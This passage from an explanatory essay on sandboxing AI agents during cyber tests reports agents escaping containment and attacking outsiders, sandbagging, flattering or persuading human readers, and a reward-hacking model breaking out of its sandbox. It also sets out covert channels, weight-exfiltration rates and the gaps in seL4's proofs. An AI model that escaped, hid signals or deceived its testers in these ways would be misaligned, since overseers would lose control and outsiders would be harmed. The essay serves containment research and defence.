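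The freeze gave Anthropic time to find problems that had built up unnoticed, but a month would be far too long to wait for an urgent security fix. A tester who learns of a serious flaw in the isolation software should stop the affected runs, install the fix and ask two people to approve the restart. Continuing the runs because the configuration is frozen would mean taking a known risk to follow a safety rule. Anthropic's freeze also did not cover its cyber evaluations, where the July incidents arose.

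### Approvers who want the same thing

Two approvers can defeat the rule by colluding. NIST suggests rotating the duty among more people, which makes it harder for any two to keep colluding. Honest approvers who share a manager and a deadline are probably a more common problem. Each may assume the other has checked the details, and neither wants to be responsible for a delay.

OpenAI's security changes after July significantly delayed its research, and delays like that can create considerable pressure. In Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company says that it will resume training only when it is confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expects to pause again. Infobae points out that OpenAI alone decides when it has reached that point.

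OpenAI has some internal separation. Its Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. OpenAI says its repairs after the Hugging Face attack went through these processes. Giving the board committee a veto over restarts after a serious breach would add an approver who doesn't report to the managers waiting for the results.

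An outside approver would be even more independent, but would need enough access to judge the repair and enough staff to answer quickly. Outside approval would be slow and expensive for routine restarts. It is easier to justify when a test has already harmed outsiders, because much of the harm from a second mistake would fall on them.

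## What isolation can guarantee, and on what assumptions

Anyone who approves or restarts a test accepts an argument that the test cannot harm people outside the sandbox. Writing the argument down makes it easier to check. It needs five premises, and each of them failed at least once in 2026.

| Premise | A case where it failed |
|---|---|
| The testers know every way out of the sandbox | OpenAI's package service led to the internet |
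| Each protective mechanism works as specified | Agents found unknown flaws in that service |
| The machines are set up as designed | Irregular's machines were online by mistake |
| People follow the rules | OpenAI staff left a training run going two hours past the limit for pausing it |
| Nothing that the design allows out can do harm | AISI's agents used their permitted internet access against outsiders |

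If all five premises are true, the test cannot harm outsiders. But a tester who is 95 per cent sure of each premise, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 77 per cent sure of all five:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

With layers of isolation, by contrast, one sound layer can be enough to stop an agent. The missing 23 per cent is the chance that the argument fails to rule out an accident. The chance of an accident may be lower, since an agent may never find the gap.

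The conclusion applies only to the test. Singh and colleagues list containment as one of six assumptions behind any claim about a released system. The others include how closely the test resembles real use and how many situations it covers, so a perfectly contained test can still give a misleading result.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have worried for half a century about whether the list of ways out is complete. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs another person's program on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from touching other files, but the program may still pass the data to that person. Preventing this is the confinement problem. In a sandboxed test, the tester corresponds to the customer and the agent to the program.

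Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. The examples below use a payroll program and a cyber test.

| Channel | Payroll program | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Leaves a file that its owner reads later | The agent leaves a note in a shared service |
| Legitimate | Hides a salary in the amount of its bill | The agent hides a message in which tasks it passes |
| Covert | Slows the computer in a pattern that another program can detect | One run does the same to another on the same machine |

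Some storage is hard to recognise, such as whether a file is open. Many systems do not let one program write to a file while another is reading it. A program with read-only access can therefore signal a 1 by opening the file and a 0 by closing it, and a second program can detect the signal by trying to write to the file. Neither program has to change the file's contents.

The simplest way to confine a program is total isolation, in which it never calls any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, because even reading from a disk calls the operating system. A looser rule lets the program call others if each is trusted or also confined. OpenAI's package service did not meet this rule, because it was connected to the internet, and so not confined, and had too many flaws to deserve trust.

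Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, which is the strongest objection to any list of ways out. One reply is that a tester can make the system simpler. A technician can count the cables that leave a room, even though nobody can list every way two programs on one processor might affect each other. A covert channel also needs a receiver, so an agent that slows its own machine tells outsiders nothing unless one of them can measure the slowdown. Another run on the same machine might be able to measure it.

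Lampson also proposed limiting how much a channel can carry when closing it would be too burdensome. Lecture notes from Purdue University report that Steven Lipner reached a similar view in 1975. He found that closing storage and legitimate channels had little effect on a system's speed, but closing covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable burden.

### Noninterference and a shared printer

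Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined "no leak" precisely in 1982 and called it noninterference. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can affect what is later visible to the second.

Suppose that Alice and Bob share a computer and that Alice's work is secret. Take any sequence of commands, w, from the two of them. Then delete Alice's commands and run the rest again. Alice does not interfere with Bob if, for every possible w,

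what Bob sees after w = what Bob sees after w without Alice's commands

Now suppose the computer numbers its print jobs. Alice prints twice, then Bob prints once, and his page is labelled "job 3". Without Alice's commands it would have been labelled "job 1", so the system fails the test. Alice could send Bob any number she liked by choosing how many jobs to print before he does.

Giving each user a separate count fixes this, because Bob's page then says "job 1" either way. But if Alice's long document keeps the printer busy, Bob waits longer for his page. The system now passes only if "what Bob sees" excludes how long he waits. A proof whose model omits time can be correct even though Alice can still signal to Bob through delays.

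If Alice is an agent and Bob is anyone outside the sandbox, no useful test can have this property, because the score has to depend on what the agent does. A tester therefore needs a version that allows named flows, such as agent to harness and harness to tester, and forbids all others. This version does not guarantee that the information in the allowed flows is harmless. Strict noninterference is a realistic aim in the opposite direction, from observer to agent, and a data diode comes close to it.

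The strict definition can also be too demanding, as the Purdue University notes illustrate with encryption. If Alice sends encrypted messages over a line that Bob can watch, Bob's view changes even though he cannot read them, which violates the definition. For a sandbox this strictness seems right, because somebody outside might have the key.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

Even a complete list of ways out does not guarantee isolation if the software guarding them has flaws. Every large program has some, and a capable agent may find them before the developers do. The best available defense is to make the critical software very small and prove that it is correct.

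The leading example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Computer-checked proofs show that its code does exactly what its specification requires, and for some configurations the proofs extend to the machine code. Further proofs show that a program running on the kernel cannot, without permission, change another program's data, block its access to resources or learn its confidential information. seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since they completed the main proof in 2009.

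Every class of code that seL4's proofs assume to be correct has turned out to contain small defects. An attacker would therefore naturally start with the assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Left out or assumed | Why a tester should care |
|---|---|
| The hardware works and nobody has tampered with it | The proofs say nothing about a faulty or altered chip |
| About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm chips, and 1,200 lines that start the kernel | People have reviewed this code, but the main proofs do not cover it |
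| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or behave properly | Network cards and GPUs normally work this way |
| Programs cannot communicate through timing | In practice they can |

The seL4 developers also name two unverified configurations, one for several processor cores and one for Intel's virtualisation features. The proofs would therefore not cover a tester's setup that used seL4 to run virtual machines on an ordinary multi-core Intel server.

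The secrecy proof originally had tighter limits. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre that developed the kernel, presented a version that applied only if staff disabled direct memory access by devices and devices could not interrupt the processor.

Timing is the largest gap, because programs that take turns on a processor can signal to each other through its shared caches. The remedy is to give each program its own part of the hardware, or to clear the shared parts between turns and then wait until a fixed time. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* explains that the Intel-type and Arm processors Sison's group examined had no way to clear some of these parts, so software could not close every timing channel. An experimental processor built with ETH Zürich has the missing features, and the group is now extending the seL4 proofs to cover timing on such hardware.

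Sison describes another gap, between the kernel and the programs that run on it. The proofs show that the kernel's code matches its specification, but nobody has yet fully proved that the specification guarantees the behaviour described in the programmers' manual. Any proof that a monitoring program is correct would have to assume this link. Sison's group has nearly finished proving it for a few cases.

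A tester could greatly strengthen the case for trusting the small component that checks an agent's requests by using a verified kernel for it. Guillotine also calls for formal proofs for this component. A proof about the kernel does not cover the rest of the test facility, which includes a harness, network equipment and a cluster manager.

### Settings and people

The security proofs for seL4 hold only if the system is configured correctly. For example, two programs meant to be isolated must not have write access to each other's memory. Even checking the configuration before every run can miss a mistake.

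Automation resolves part of this objection. For some configurations, seL4's developers provide a language for describing which program may access what, and a start-up program that provably sets up the machine to match that description. The description can still be wrong, just as software that passes attestation can be.

Rules that people have to follow are weaker than settings, because following them takes time and breaking them usually has no immediate consequence. Software can enforce the rules instead. For instance, a launch service can reject a configuration with only one signature. The tester then has to trust fewer people, but still has to trust whoever maintains the launch service, and now has to rely on its software too.

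### What a slow channel can carry

Suppose that the first four premises hold and information leaves only through channels the tester has approved or limited. Whether it can do harm depends partly on how much gets out. The time needed to send a secret is its size in bits divided by the speed of the channel. For one terabyte of weights at 10 bits per second:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10 = 8 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 25,000 years

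and for a 256-bit encryption key:

256 ÷ 10 ≈ 26 seconds

The table adds a page of 3,000 characters and two faster channels. One runs at one megabit per second, the speed used earlier to illustrate the hardware cap that Thiergart and colleagues propose. The other runs at about 700 bits per second, roughly what a receiver could have signalled by timing its acknowledgements in the military network described earlier.

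| Speed, bits per second | One terabyte of weights | One page of text | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 93 days | 0.02 seconds | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 700 | 360 years | 34 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 | 25,000 years | 40 minutes | 26 seconds |

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that model weights are unusually large for secrets, and that a limit on uploads is relatively simple to enforce. Such a limit could work even against an intruder who has taken over every server behind it. Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025 and aims eventually to make them so low that a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed.

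The 93 days are an upper estimate, because a thief can compress the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports compressing weights by a factor of 16 to 100. At this speed, the transfer would then take about 6 days with 16-fold compression, or 22 hours with 100-fold. The paper calculates the chance of success as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days. If p is 5 per cent, a thief who needs 93 days has a less than 1 per cent chance of success, but one who needs 6 days has a chance of about 74 per cent. To make the transfer take 93 days even with the strongest compression, the tester would have to lower the cap a hundredfold, to 10,000 bits per second.

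A public service cannot cap its output nearly that low. A large data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day, about the same size as the weights, according to an estimate in the discussion of *Text compression can help secure model weights*. A test produces much less. If each of 10,000 runs generates a million tokens, at about four bytes per token, the total is 40 gigabytes, which takes under four days to send at one megabit per second. Sending it at the lower cap would take about a year, so the tester would have to compress the transcripts too, or have people read them on site.

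Lowering the cap does little to protect small secrets. To make a 256-bit key take 93 days to leak, a tester would have to slow the channel to one bit every nine hours, which is too slow to get a transcript out. Insights into how to build better models can also be small secrets, and RAND notes that they can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen.

Small secrets therefore need different protection. The best method is to keep them out of the sandbox, as testers do when a program outside it holds the API key. Testers can also make secrets expire. If a key changed every 10 seconds, a 10-bit channel would carry less than half of it before it expired, but a faster channel could leak the whole key in that time.

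### Is containment uncomputable?

Limiting the amount that leaves would matter less if a program could examine each action and block only the harmful ones. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no program can do this reliably for a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program, R, on an input, D, that describes the state of the world.
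2. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever R would harm people and lets it act otherwise.
3. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always answers correctly.
4. R and D can be arbitrarily complex, so the machine could imitate any other program on any input.
5. No procedure can answer correctly for every program, so containment is uncomputable.

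The last step relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. For any program T, we can build a larger program that runs T and then, if T stops, harms people. The larger program does harm exactly when T stops, so the Harm procedure, if it existed, would reveal whether T stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

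The mathematics is sound. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), argues that the result concerns a single procedure for all programs and does not prevent proofs about a particular program. No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The seL4 proofs are an example in software.

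CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This is little help in a cyber test, where the agent has a command line so that it can write and run any program.

A sandbox has a simpler way around the theorem. The definition in step 2 requires the control strategy to let every harmless action through, but a sandbox can block harmless actions too. Suppose the troublesome program runs in a sandbox that ends every run after ten hours and blocks all traffic to public addresses. If T is still running after ten hours, the sandbox ends the run. If T stops after five hours, the program moves on to its harmful part but has no connection to use. The sandbox doesn't need to determine whether T will stop or whether the blocked traffic was dangerous.

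The proof takes isolation for granted. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that T cannot hurt anyone while it runs, because it is cut off from the world. They also require the Harm procedure to simulate a dangerous program without any outside effect. At one point they suppose that the superintelligence is perfectly contained and ask whether experts could determine when to let it out. Their theorem is mainly about that decision, and the paper's title claims more than the paper proves.

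Refusing too much makes a sandbox less useful, however. A sandbox that lets nothing out is safe but useless, and Alfonseca and colleagues make the same point about sealing an AI in a metal cage that blocks all signals. At least one result has to reach the tester. A rule about network addresses is easy to apply, but there is no similarly simple rule for deciding whether a paragraph will mislead its reader. A developer who uses the results to decide on release faces the same difficulty, because the only completely cautious decision is never to release anything.

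Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could at best make the error rate arbitrarily small, but not zero. Engineers accept such rates in aircraft and bridges, but a rate measured on typical programs is less reassuring against an agent that is searching for cases where the method fails.

### The person who reads the answers

Network rules cannot stop an agent from influencing the people meant to read its output. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found even this narrow design hard to control. An oracle could flatter, bribe or threaten its readers. It could also give useful answers for months until they trusted it with more access.

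In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in typed conversations and persuaded volunteers to let it out. He did not publish the conversations, so the experiment shows that persuasion can work but not how often.

Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to allow only yes-or-no answers. This limits each answer to one bit, but many answers together can carry a message. A list of passes and fails on 1,000 tasks contains 1,000 bits, enough to encode 125 characters for anyone who knows the code. Publishing only the total number of passes reduces this to about 10 bits. Like the bill in Lampson's example, the cyber test's score is a legitimate output that can carry hidden information.

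Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine what goes into such a channel. For a test, this means fixing the format of the result before the run and having the scorer, not the agent, fill it in. The people who read free text from the agent should also be unable to change the sandbox, so that an agent that persuades one of them gains nothing directly.

A very short message can still do great harm. A sandbagging model can give the false answer "not dangerous" in one bit, so neither bandwidth limits nor careful formatting helps.

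Using an AI to read the records raises similar doubts. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, says the investigators do not believe the model under investigation deceived them while helping to read the records, but they cannot confirm this.

### Cut the cable, copy the biologists or improve the models

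Experts drew different lessons from the summer of 2026. In Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026), Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggests cutting the internet connection entirely. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University says testing environments should be treated like laboratories that contain viruses and bacteria. Cotra tells Axios that focusing only on securing the test environment is a "losing battle", because in six months agents will be much more capable and, with the same motives, will look just as hard for holes.

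Wang's proposal helps most with the list of ways out. It also weakens Cotra's argument, because an agent cannot use a cable that is not there, however good it is at hacking. Her argument still fully applies to boundaries made of complicated software, where a more capable agent can find flaws that its predecessor missed. But not every connection can be removed, because some tests need the live web and even a sealed test has to send out results for people to read.

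Biological laboratories are a useful guide to choosing isolation levels and training staff. They work at one of four safety levels, depending on the microbe and the work planned with it. At the highest level, staff wear sealed suits or work through sealed cabinets, and air leaves only through filters. An equivalent system for AI would match the isolation to the model and the task, train everyone who enters, and treat small breaches as warnings. AISI and OpenAI already reserve their strictest isolation for high-risk work.

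The comparison with biological containment fails where the agent's intelligence matters. Unlike a virus, a model may be able to read the laboratory's procedures, look for a flaw in the barrier or talk to the technician. Biologists can test a barrier against a fixed threat and expect the result to hold for years, while a sandbox that contained one model may fail to contain a newer one a few months later. But a tester can pause a model instantly and examine its complete state, which nobody can do with an outbreak.

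Dan Lahav, who heads Irregular, told the same newspaper that the risk is manageable but that containment is a very hard research challenge. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that machines in Irregular's own test environments had been online by mistake. Preventing that failure required no research, only the kind of routine connection check that a biological laboratory would insist on.

Anthropic agrees with Cotra that containment does not address why a model takes dangerous actions. To study one possible cause, the company trained a model on 80 real training environments where models could cheat. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than any of the production models Anthropic compared it with. Fixing flawed training environments should therefore reduce the number of agents that try to escape, which helps with all five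 premises.

Testers still cannot assume that a new model will behave well when they argue that it is contained, because the tests are partly meant to find out how it behaves.
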